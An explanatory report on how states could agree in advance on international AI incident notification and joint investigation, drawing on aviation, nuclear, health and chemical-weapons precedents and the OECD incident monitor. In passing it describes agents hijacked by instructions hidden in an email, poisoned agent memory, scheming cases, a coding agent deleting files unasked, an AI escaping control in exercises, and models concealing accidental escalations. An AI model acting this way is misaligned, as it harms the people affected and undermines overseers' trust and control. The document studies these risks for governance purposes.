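# Agreeing in Advance on International AI Incident Reporting and Joint Investigation

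## What it means to agree on reporting and investigation before an AI incident

International AI incident reporting means telling other governments when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. In a joint investigation, investigators from two or more affected states share evidence and work under agreed rules. Aviation, nuclear power and public health have had such arrangements for decades. AI has far less, with a few reporting laws, competing definitions and many proposals. ChinaTechNews's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

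Suppose a power grid fails in country A on a winter evening. The utility used AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own through software tools, to help balance supply and demand. The agents ran on a model from a company in country B, a rival of A. By morning several people are dead, and A's government has to decide what to say about B.

Four explanations are possible on the first day. The agents may have malfunctioned, for example by misreading a sensor and disconnecting a plant that the grid needed. A third party may have misused them, for example a criminal group that hid instructions in an email the agents read. B may have sabotaged the grid, through the model or by other means. Or a line may have failed while the agents happened to be running, without the AI contributing to the failure.

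After an incident, the people who run the equipment may be unable to tell whether the cause was tampering, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or ordinary error. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but an expert in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) thought that most of them could not work out afterwards what such a system had read or done, or why. If the records show only the agents' final action, tampering can look like a fault in the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which poisoned memory shared among agents looked like misalignment. Misalignment is also hard to distinguish from incompetence. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have been pursuing some other goal or may have misunderstood the request. *Scheming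 in the wild* (2026), which collects such cases from open sources, treats doubtful ones as ordinary error.

The closest real parallel is the Mumbai blackout of 12 October 2020, which did not involve AI. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), one of the four high-voltage lines into the city was already down for repairs that morning. A damaged insulator knocked out a second at about 4:30, a fault at a hydro station later overloaded a third, and operators cut the last one after they saw it sparking. Local power stations could not carry the load. State officials, worried about tensions with China, then asked the police cyber unit to investigate. The unit found at least 14 trojans (hidden malicious programs) in the grid's control networks, probably the work of hackers backed by the Chinese state, but the intrusion had not caused the blackout.

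Indian ministers publicly contradicted each other about the cause of the outage. A state minister spoke of sabotage, while the federal power minister, R. K. Singh, blamed human error, according to The Independent. China's embassy denied the allegations, NDTV reported. The two countries were in a border conflict at the time. Engineers who find another country's malware on a failed grid have learned something important about that country, but the malware may have had nothing to do with the failure.

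### Notification, fact-finding and attribution

After the grid fails, the two governments have three separate tasks, which proposals often treat as one. Notification is one state or company telling another party that an incident has happened, before anyone knows its cause. In the example, the company in B sees its agents sending odd commands, and B's government calls A's government the same night. Fact-finding establishes what happened and what caused it, without deciding who is at fault. Attribution names the person, company or state responsible.

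Notification has to be quick. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado want certain events to trigger an international alert before anyone has confirmed harm. One such event is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They argue that the time to intervene is short and that no single party can see the whole path from the theft to the damage.

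Fact-finding takes much longer. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, an expert panel under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, took almost eleven months to publish its final report (ENTSO-E, 2026). The panel's 49 members traced the failure to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Incidents involving AI agents require different evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators may also need to rerun the incident on the same version of the model. The developer and the company that deployed the agent hold nearly all of what investigators need, so in the example much of it is in B.

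Attribution also draws on evidence such as motives, money trails and server ownership, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes, and intelligence services will not want to share much of what they know with a rival. Even good fact-finding can leave attribution open. Investigators might show that a hidden instruction in an email triggered the agents' actions but still not know who wrote it.

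Political leaders tend not to wait for the facts. Within a day or so of the Iberian blackout, Spain's top criminal court announced that it was looking into cyber sabotage, although the grid operator saw no sign of an intrusion (World Economic Forum, 2025). Catalan News' *Spain launches official probe into blackout as court investigates possible cyberterrorism* (2025) reports that the prime minister promised, the day after the blackout, to hold private operators accountable where necessary. These reactions came quickly even though Spain had no rival to accuse.

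*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND on four crisis exercises, examines how leaders might respond when a rival country may be responsible for an incident. Players acted as senior US national security officials after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and struck power and water systems. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Mobilising against China is incompatible with working closely with it. The players asked for a way to tell an accident from an attack, and for a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis.

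The RAND games had about 50 players, roughly two-thirds of them analysts, and RAND built the scenario around loss of control. The games are evidence of what such people would want to know, which is weaker than evidence of what would help. Still, uncertainty about who or what is responsible is a reasonable thing to plan for. The scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* also began with ambiguous intelligence about loss of control at an AI company, then added signs of foreign interference. The RAND players also found steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Prompt notification would help with those steps even if responsibility was never established.

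Notification should be kept separate from fact-finding and attribution for a practical reason: if a telephone call counts as an admission of fault, a government will consult its lawyers before it calls. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren separate notification procedures from what they call post-incident consultation and review, though that second heading is broad enough to cover both fact-finding and attribution.

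### Incidents, near misses and no-blame investigations

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This is a shortened version of the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The full definition lists the kinds of harm that count.

By this definition, the grid failure is an AI incident only if the agents helped to cause it. This makes a duty to notify awkward to draft, because nobody knows the cause on the first day, and requiring proof could delay notification for as long as the Iberian panel took. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence of tests for alerting other countries, the first of which is whether AI was a cause. Suspicion therefore has to be enough to meet that test, and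 Gomez and colleagues attach levels of confidence to it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an operator in A had cancelled the agents' command in time, the evening would have ended as a near miss. There is no settled view on whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act focus mainly on harm that has occurred. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems.

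Definitions that require harm would exclude near misses such as one in spring 2026. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that relays a CNN report, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Nobody was harmed. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. A military would prefer to keep such an event quiet, even though a rival would want to know about it.

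A no-blame investigation aims only to prevent a recurrence and is kept separate from liability and punishment. Civil aviation works this way under Annex 13, the international rules for accident inquiries, and Gomez and colleagues note that those rules also cover near misses. The rationale is that engineers and companies disclose more when what they say will not be used against them in a lawsuit. The Iberian blackout panel is an example from power grids. Experts from two operators unaffected by the blackout chaired it, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that its conclusions faulted nobody. A court can still run its own case, as long as it gathers its own evidence.

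### Why the promise has to come first

Godek and Elmgren want the United States and China to build their channels before they need them in a crisis. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what an early promise can achieve. The numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real state.

Country A starts out with a 30% belief that B caused the blackout deliberately. Call B "guilty" if it did and "innocent" otherwise, even if B's model was at fault. An innocent B would notify A with probability 0.8. A guilty B would do so with probability 0.6, since it too wants to look helpful. B notifies. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, compares the two ways this could have come about:

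- guilty, and notifies: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- innocent, and notifies: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

A now puts the probability that B is guilty at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 24%. The call changed this estimate little because a guilty state can pick up the phone almost as easily as an innocent one.

Suppose that B had promised, years before, to give A's investigators access to the logs, the model and the engineers after any serious incident. An innocent B would keep the promise with probability 0.7 and a guilty B with probability 0.1. The same arithmetic, starting from 24%, gives the following results.

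| What B does after notifying | Probability if innocent | Probability if guilty | A's belief that B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had promised access; gives it, and nothing incriminating turns up | 0.7 | 0.1 | about 4% |
| Had promised access; refuses | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 49% |
| Had promised nothing; gives access, and nothing incriminating turns up | 0.15 | 0.05 | about 10% |
| Had promised nothing; refuses | 0.85 | 0.95 | about 26% |

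Without a promise, almost any state would refuse, so a refusal leaves A's belief at about 26%, close to where it was. With a promise, A learns something from either answer. The promise does not make A less suspicious on average, since before B answers A should expect to end up at 24% with or without it, but it does help A tell an innocent B from a guilty one. These figures assume that a guilty B that admits investigators has left nothing for them to find. If investigators would catch such a B half the time, a clean result would lower A's belief to about 2%.

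The result depends on the assumption that a promise raises an innocent state's willingness from 0.15 to 0.7 and barely changes a guilty state's. Something like this is plausible because a state that has made the promise can decide before a crisis which records it will show, to whom and where. Without that preparation, a state that gets the request from a rival during a crisis will probably refuse.

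The evidence may also be gone by then. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, a US developer, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both it and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored neither. If an inquiry took two months to negotiate, investigators could find no logs, because only a rule already in place before the incident can make a company keep them.

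The example leaves out secrecy, which may lead even an innocent state to refuse. Ezell and colleagues list users' prompts and the documentation of proprietary models among the sensitive material that investigators could need. If secrecy cut an innocent B's chance of honouring its promise from 0.7 to 0.3, most innocent states would refuse, and a refusal would raise A's belief only to about 29%. A promise of access to everything could therefore be less useful than a narrower one that states would keep.

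Evidence may also be false. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that AI may be good at false-flag operations, such as by writing scripts in the style of a known hacking group. A third state could attack A's grid and plant evidence implicating B, and an innocent B that let inspectors in would then help to incriminate itself. B could also doctor its own logs. If a guilty B trusted its forgeries enough to grant access half the time, a clean inspection would lower A's estimate of the probability that B was responsible only from 24% to about 19%.

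The calculation also assumes that A reasons calmly and starts with only a moderate suspicion of sabotage. If A began 80% sure of sabotage, it would still be 30% sure after a notification and a clean inspection. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some reason to expect strong initial suspicion. Language models played rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and 18 of the games included at least one accidental escalation. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents tended to read accidents as aggression. Governments may behave differently from AI models, but the study notes that scholars have documented the same tendency in real crises. If governments also fail to tell their opponents about accidents, 0.8 is a high estimate of how often an innocent state would call.

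## How rival states have investigated air, nuclear, disease and chemical incidents, 1944 to 2025

Real incidents are better evidence than simulated crises of how governments behave. Since 1944 governments have agreed on rules for investigating plane crashes, nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and chemical attacks. In each field, a case later arose in which a powerful state controlled evidence that others wanted, or protected an accused ally.

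### Annex 13 and plane crashes

Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires a state to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory. Annex 13 sets out the procedure. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the annex in 1951 and has amended it about 20 times since.

Suppose an airliner designed and built in France, and registered and operated in Brazil, crashes in Kenya. Kenya leads the investigation as the "State of Occurrence". It has to secure the wreckage and notify Brazil, France and ICAO "with a minimum of delay", though there is no deadline in hours. The notification includes the type of aircraft, the place and the number of dead. Kenya must send it without waiting for missing details, and does not have to give a cause.

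Kenya can run the investigation itself or delegate it to another state or a regional body. Brazil and France may each appoint an accredited representative, normally a professional investigator, who can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), an earlier edition of the Annex, gives these representatives the right to visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the read-out of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return they must share what they know and may not disclose findings without Kenya's consent. A state whose only link to the crash is that its citizens died has far fewer rights. Its expert can visit the site, follow the investigation's progress and see the facts Kenya has cleared for release.

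A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Kenya may keep the preliminary report confidential. A state that misses the 12-month deadline must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation*. Kenya must also send Brazil and France the draft final report. Under the 2010 edition of Annex 13, they had 60 days to comment, and Kenya had to either amend the report or, if they preferred, print their comments with it. Neither country could stop Kenya from publishing the report.

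Alongside its no-blame rule, Annex 13 limits the use of evidence. Investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation unless the competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. If investigators suspect an attack on the aircraft, they must tell the aviation security authorities at once. Annex 13 has no procedure for deciding which state was behind an attack.

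It also cannot force a state to open its territory. Under the current edition, if Kenya failed to investigate, Brazil could ask to take over, and if Kenya did not reply within 30 days, Brazil should proceed with whatever information it had. Brazil would not necessarily gain the right to see the site or the wreckage.

### Korean Air Lines 007

Early on 1 September 1983, local time, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage. All 269 people on board died. The aircraft had strayed over Soviet territory on Kamchatka and Sakhalin, and crashed into the sea off Sakhalin's southwest coast.

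Martynov (1992), in *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, reviewed the Soviet records for the Russian Foreign Ministry. On 1 September a senior State Department official asked a Soviet diplomat for an explanation, and half an hour after that meeting the secretary of state gave journalists the American version. A Soviet government statement of 2 September claimed that an intruding aircraft had ignored warning shots and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. Moscow did not acknowledge until 6 September that an interceptor had carried out an order "to halt the flight", and it now called the flight an American intelligence operation.

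The two sides also disagreed about who should investigate. When an aircraft crashes in international waters, the state that registered it leads the inquiry, according to Britain's air accident investigation agency (AAIB, 2025). That would have been South Korea, which had asked the United States and Japan to search for the wreckage on its behalf. The Soviet Union claimed the right to investigate under Article 26, saying the incident had occurred on its territory. It refused to let a South Korean attend when it handed over some of the debris.

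Ten countries asked the UN Security Council to have the Secretary-General investigate and report within 14 days. Nine members voted for the resolution on 12 September, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. Four days later ICAO's Council, where no country has a veto, told its own Secretary General to investigate. The Soviet government instructed its delegates to "categorically reject" any investigation through ICAO. ICAO's Assembly endorsed the inquiry anyway, by 65 votes to 10 with 26 abstentions.

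ICAO's Secretary General, Yves Lambert, visited the Soviet Union in November. Soviet officials briefed him on their own investigation and gave him a document concluding that the flight had been a spy mission, but they did not give him the flight recorders. Soviet divers had salvaged the recorders within two months of the crash, according to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of ICAO's later report, so the Soviets probably had them by the time he arrived. South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* describes a Soviet cover-up that lasted almost a decade.

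The first ICAO report, in December 1983, therefore had to rely on hypotheses about why the aircraft had left its route. When the Council discussed it the following March, the Soviet delegation objected that the report's conclusions were unproven, although the Soviet Union itself held the best evidence, which the investigators lacked. The tactic had some success. Only Czechoslovakia joined the Soviet Union in voting against the resolution condemning the shooting, but nine members abstained. As Martynov recounts, the Council's president thought the Soviet delegation had convinced many developing countries that the spying claim had some merit.

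The recorders became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin handed documents to South Korean and American representatives and expressed regret that his country "did not tell the truth about what happened" (The Moscow Times, *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S.*). South Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript instead of the recorder itself (The Moscow Times, *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*). In December, ICAO's Council decided to complete the inquiry, and in January 1993 Russia gave ICAO the original tapes.

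The second inquiry was fast. Between 28 January and 13 February ICAO sent its team to the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, where it interviewed three of the divers. ICAO had French government laboratories process the recorder tapes. To check whether the tapes were genuine, investigators examined them physically and compared them with other data, and found no contradictions. The team discussed its findings with all four countries in May, and ICAO had the flight re-created in a simulator in Seoul at South Korea's suggestion. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) is dated 28 May, a little over five months after the Council's decision. The Council lifted the restriction on the report in June, in ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993).

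The tapes showed that the autopilot had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after Anchorage until the missile hit. The crew had either left it in heading mode or switched it to the navigation system when the aircraft was already too far off track for the system to take over. Nothing suggested that they knew they were off course. The first team had included this explanation among its hypotheses in 1983 but could not confirm it. The evidence did not support the early Soviet claim of a spy mission. It also contradicted Washington's early allegation that Soviet commanders knew the aircraft was an airliner, because they had assumed it was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. However, they had not made exhaustive efforts to identify it, and had not tried to call the crew on the distress frequency.

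ICAO sought the same kind of fact-finding in 1983 and 1992, but the government holding the evidence had changed. A case from 1988 also suggests that an inquiry depends on that government's position. That July the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States admitted it the same day. Iran asked for an ICAO investigation, and the Security Council unanimously welcomed it. The United States voted for the resolution, although it could have vetoed it. It had less to lose from an inquiry because it had already admitted shooting down the plane.

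### The Early Notification Convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radioactivity that morning. On 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force on 27 October.

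IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and be significant for another state's radiological safety. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. As with Annex 13, there is no limit in hours. It must then promptly provide the information it has, which includes:

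- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the assumed or established cause
- the character of the release and how it will probably develop
- weather conditions, radiation measurements and protective steps

The treaty allows a government to report an assumed cause, so it can report before it understands what has happened. Each state must also keep a point of contact available at all times. This ensures only that someone can answer, and the military hotlines between Washington and Beijing have the same limitation.

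The treaty has large exemptions. A state need not report an accident if it expects the effects to stay within its borders, and it makes that judgment itself. For the same reason, states need not report most near misses. The treaty covers any reactor "wherever located", including naval ones, but does not list nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of unlisted accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers said at the time that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The treaty does not provide for investigations. An affected state can ask for more information and consultations, but it cannot send inspectors.

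In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, in the air. No country had reported a release. Regulators combined the readings with weather data and calculated that the most plausible origin was between the Volga and the Urals, in Russia, according to *Release of Ruthenium-106* by the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG). A Russian institute set up an international scientific commission, which met in January and April 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source. ENSREG asked whether experts could take measurements on site and did not get a positive answer.

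A later scientific study used data from 176 measuring stations in 29 countries. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that the study traced the release to Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Russia has denied that Mayak was the source. Even if the study is right, Russia may not have broken the treaty, because the amounts reaching other countries were small and the treaty's duty depends on how significant they were for safety.

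European governments had built or strengthened many of these monitoring networks after Chernobyl. In 2017 the networks did more than the treaty to reveal the release. Their measurements could show roughly where the material came from, but finding out what had gone wrong there would have required access to the site.

### The International Health Regulations and the origins of COVID-19

After China was slow to report SARS in 2002 and 2003, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, their binding rules on outbreaks, in 2005. The revised rules set clearer deadlines than the aviation and nuclear rules. National authorities should assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning of it. If it may be an international emergency, they have to notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

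An annex to the Regulations contains a decision instrument, in effect a flowchart. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

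Two positive answers are enough to require notification, so officials can decide whether to notify before they know the cause. They must report one case of smallpox to WHO even if nobody else falls ill. Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate triggers for AI on this list.

WHO can act on reports from other sources without waiting for the government. It can ask the state to verify them, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO first dealt with COVID-19 this way. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked for information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided some on 3 January. WHO can also share what it knows with other countries if a state refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, but it has no right to enter a country and collect evidence.

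WHO therefore had to negotiate an investigation into the origins of the virus. In May 2020 its member states asked it to help identify the animal source and how the virus reached people. WHO and China agreed on terms of reference in July. Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, of early patients, hospital records, markets and animals. International experts would then review the results with them and plan further work. The terms did not provide for an audit of Wuhan's laboratories, although a laboratory escape was one of the main hypotheses.

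The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The visitors spent four weeks in China in January and February 2021, the first two in quarantine, and a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said that they had asked for the raw data on 174 early cases and received a summary. The report, published in March, ranked four explanations:

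| Explanation | The joint team's assessment |
|---|---|
| Spread from bats through another animal | Likely to very likely |
| Spread directly from the original animal host | Possible to likely |
| Spread through frozen food | Possible |
| A laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disputed the last assessment on the day the report came out. He said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. The United States and 13 other governments criticised the study's delay and its lack of access to complete data. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later told Danish television that the Chinese side had agreed to include the laboratory hypothesis only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. The ranking was therefore partly negotiated. It may still have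 been right, but readers could not tell how much of it rested on evidence.

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan. WHO then created a standing expert group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, and chose its members itself. The group's June 2025 report on COVID-19 found that the weight of the available evidence suggested spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied material the group had requested, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the laboratories' work and safety conditions. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three asked to have their names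 removed from the report.

As in the example of countries A and B, China's refusals revealed little, because it had never promised to open its laboratories. Observers could interpret the refusals as confirmation of a leak or as habitual secrecy, depending on what they already suspected. An earlier promise of access might also have produced some of the data while samples and memories were fresh.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria

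In Syria, governments let international investigators identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, already had a fact-finding mission there. The mission could establish whether these weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to name who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. It was to identify the individuals, groups or governments involved in cases where the fact-finding mission had concluded that chemical weapons had been used or probably had been.

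In 2016 the mechanism found Syrian government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard agent attack. The Council, again with Russia's support, nevertheless extended the mandate for another year that November.

The hardest case was Khan Shaykhun, a town under opposition control where sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. The town was too dangerous for the investigators to visit, so they worked from witness interviews, videos, analysis of the crater, and samples that others had collected. They also found that the sarin's chemistry matched material from Syria's own chemical stockpile, which the OPCW had obtained when Syria gave it up in 2013 and 2014. On 26 October the mechanism reported that it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible.

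Russia had vetoed an extension of the mandate two days earlier, arguing that the Council should see the report first. It later criticized the investigators for not visiting the site and for relying on samples that the opposition had handled. These were fair questions about method, though the match with the stockpile did not depend on a visit. Russia vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November, the second of which would have extended the mandate by only 30 days, and the mechanism ended.

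The joint mechanism's findings remained, and its function passed to the OPCW in June 2018, when members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. No state has a veto in the OPCW. Its new team later attributed further attacks to the Syrian air force, including one in Douma in 2018 that the joint mechanism had been unable to examine. Syria refused to cooperate with the team, and Russia rejected its legitimacy.

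### Which features survived political conflict

| | KAL 007 | Ruthenium-106 | COVID-19 origins | Chemical attacks in Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Vote of ICAO's Council | Readings outside Russia, with no notification | Request from WHO's member states | Finding that chemical weapons were probably used |
| Access | Briefings in 1983, cooperation in 1993 | No agreement to on-site measurements | Four-week visit on negotiated terms | Cooperation compulsory on paper, no visit to Khan Shaykhun |
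| Control of evidence | Moscow held the recorders until 1993 | Foreign stations had air samples, Russia had the suspected sites | Mostly China | Divided among Syria, its opponents and the OPCW |
| Power to name a culprit | No formal power of attribution | None | None | Yes |
| Veto | Used in the Security Council, unavailable in ICAO | None, but no joint conclusion without Russia | None, but the joint text needed China's agreement | Ended the mechanism in 2017 |

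These are difficult cases, and they are weak evidence of how well Annex 13 or the Health Regulations work in ordinary years, when the state in charge usually has good reasons to cooperate. A serious AI incident between rivals might look more like these cases than like ordinary ones.

Access that depended on the accused state's consent failed whenever that state expected to lose by granting it. Deadlines did not help much, because a state that has decided to withhold something can miss them with little consequence. The no-blame rule did not help with KAL 007, because the Soviet government already stood accused of a deliberate act when ICAO began its inquiry, and a promise not to apportion liability would not have protected it from damaging facts.

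Evidence outside the accused state's control held up best. Russia could not switch off air monitors in other countries, and Syria could not take back the chemicals it had surrendered. In both cases somebody had collected the evidence, or built the means to collect it, before the dispute began. The origins study had little evidence of this kind, which is one reason it remains unresolved. But the ruthenium readings pointed only to a region and then, with further work, to a probable facility. They did not reveal what had happened inside it. In the grid failure example, the utility's logs of its agents' commands would be similar evidence. Country A could examine them without B's permission, but it would still need B's records to find out why the model had issued those commands.

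Forums without a veto were also better able to continue investigating than the Security Council. ICAO and the OPCW both continued their work after the Council had blocked or ended an inquiry. But moving an investigation to a forum that decides by majority vote did not make the accused state cooperate, and it let that state call the investigators partisan. Designers of proposed bodies for attributing cyberattacks face the same trade-off.

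The power to name a culprit may not have been what destroyed the mechanism in Syria. Russia agreed to create it, and agreed to renew it after it had blamed the Syrian government for three attacks. Russia's opposition hardened over Khan Shaykhun, where the finding was graver and the United States had already bombed a Syrian airbase in response. Even so, a body that attributes attacks and needs a permanent member's consent every year has little protection once that member's ally is the culprit. ICAO's inquiry into KAL 007 had no such expiry date. ICAO could return to the case after nine years because it still existed, had kept its earlier findings, and could examine the tapes once a different government in Moscow was willing to hand them over.

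## The OECD's incident definitions, monitor and reporting framework, 2023 to 2026

Europe's air monitors detected ruthenium in 2017 even though no country had reported a release. AI has no comparable detection system. The closest thing to a shared record of AI failures is a few public databases, which depend on what companies, victims and journalists disclose. Since 2023 the OECD has added standard definitions, an automated news monitor and a common reporting form.

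### The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article or a company's statement. Human editors decide whether to accept it, and they group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. Annotators can then add detail using separate taxonomies, the largest of which has 70 criteria. The collection has some sampling bias because submission is voluntary, according to the notes to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the harm in each incident.

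AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. It also takes submissions from the public, which its editors review. Its scope is wider because it includes controversies, such as a public dispute over a surveillance system that has not demonstrably harmed anyone. Adding the two collections together would therefore not give a count of AI incidents.

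### Incidents, serious incidents and hazards

In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group to agree on terms. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the resulting definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The full definition of an AI incident covers single events and series of events, and it counts harm that the AI caused directly or indirectly. The harm has to be of at least one of four kinds:

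- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These categories are broad. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to a company's reputation. Election interference may count as disruption of infrastructure in one country and as harm to a community in another.

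A serious AI incident involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death. Disruption to infrastructure qualifies only if it is serious and irreversible. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

Several people died in the power grid example, so the event would be a serious incident if the agents helped cause it. If nobody had died, the two governments could argue over whether a blackout that ended the next morning was irreversible. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction judge seriousness for itself. Their definition follows the wording then proposed for the EU's AI Act, though the EU and California now have their own legal definitions.

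An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, so the chatbot report that almost led American special forces to board a Chinese cargo ship would be a hazard, and probably a serious one.

The hazard definition would be more useful than the incident definition at the start of a crisis. Suppose the company in country B sees its agents sending odd commands to A's grid. That malfunction could plausibly cause a blackout, so it is a hazard whether or not it caused this one. The company could report it at once without admitting that its agents had killed anyone, and the two governments could reclassify the event when they knew more. The drawback is that the definition's phrase "could plausibly lead to" excludes very little.

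None of the definitions depends on whether harm crosses a border, so a government could classify an event correctly and still not know whether to notify other countries.

### How the monitor turns news into records

The OECD released its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023, partly as what OECD's *AI Incidents* calls a "reality check" on the definitions. The monitor relies on news because companies and governments do not disclose many incidents publicly, and the OECD expects the press to cover only a small subset. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

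1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem to have nothing to do with AI incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, using a summary.
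3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If an event labelled as an incident has three articles and the models label two of them as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
4. A further model, o3-mini, writes the record from three articles. The articles come from different outlets, and the selection favours outlets that rank highly in their own countries.
5. Software finds the ten existing records whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor creates a new record.

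The monitor repeats this process every day for events that are one to four days old. Articles that appear later probably go into a separate record. Each record contains a title, a date, a short summary and an explanation of why the model assigned its label. It also links to articles and has tags for details such as country, industry, type of harm, people affected and how autonomously the AI acted.

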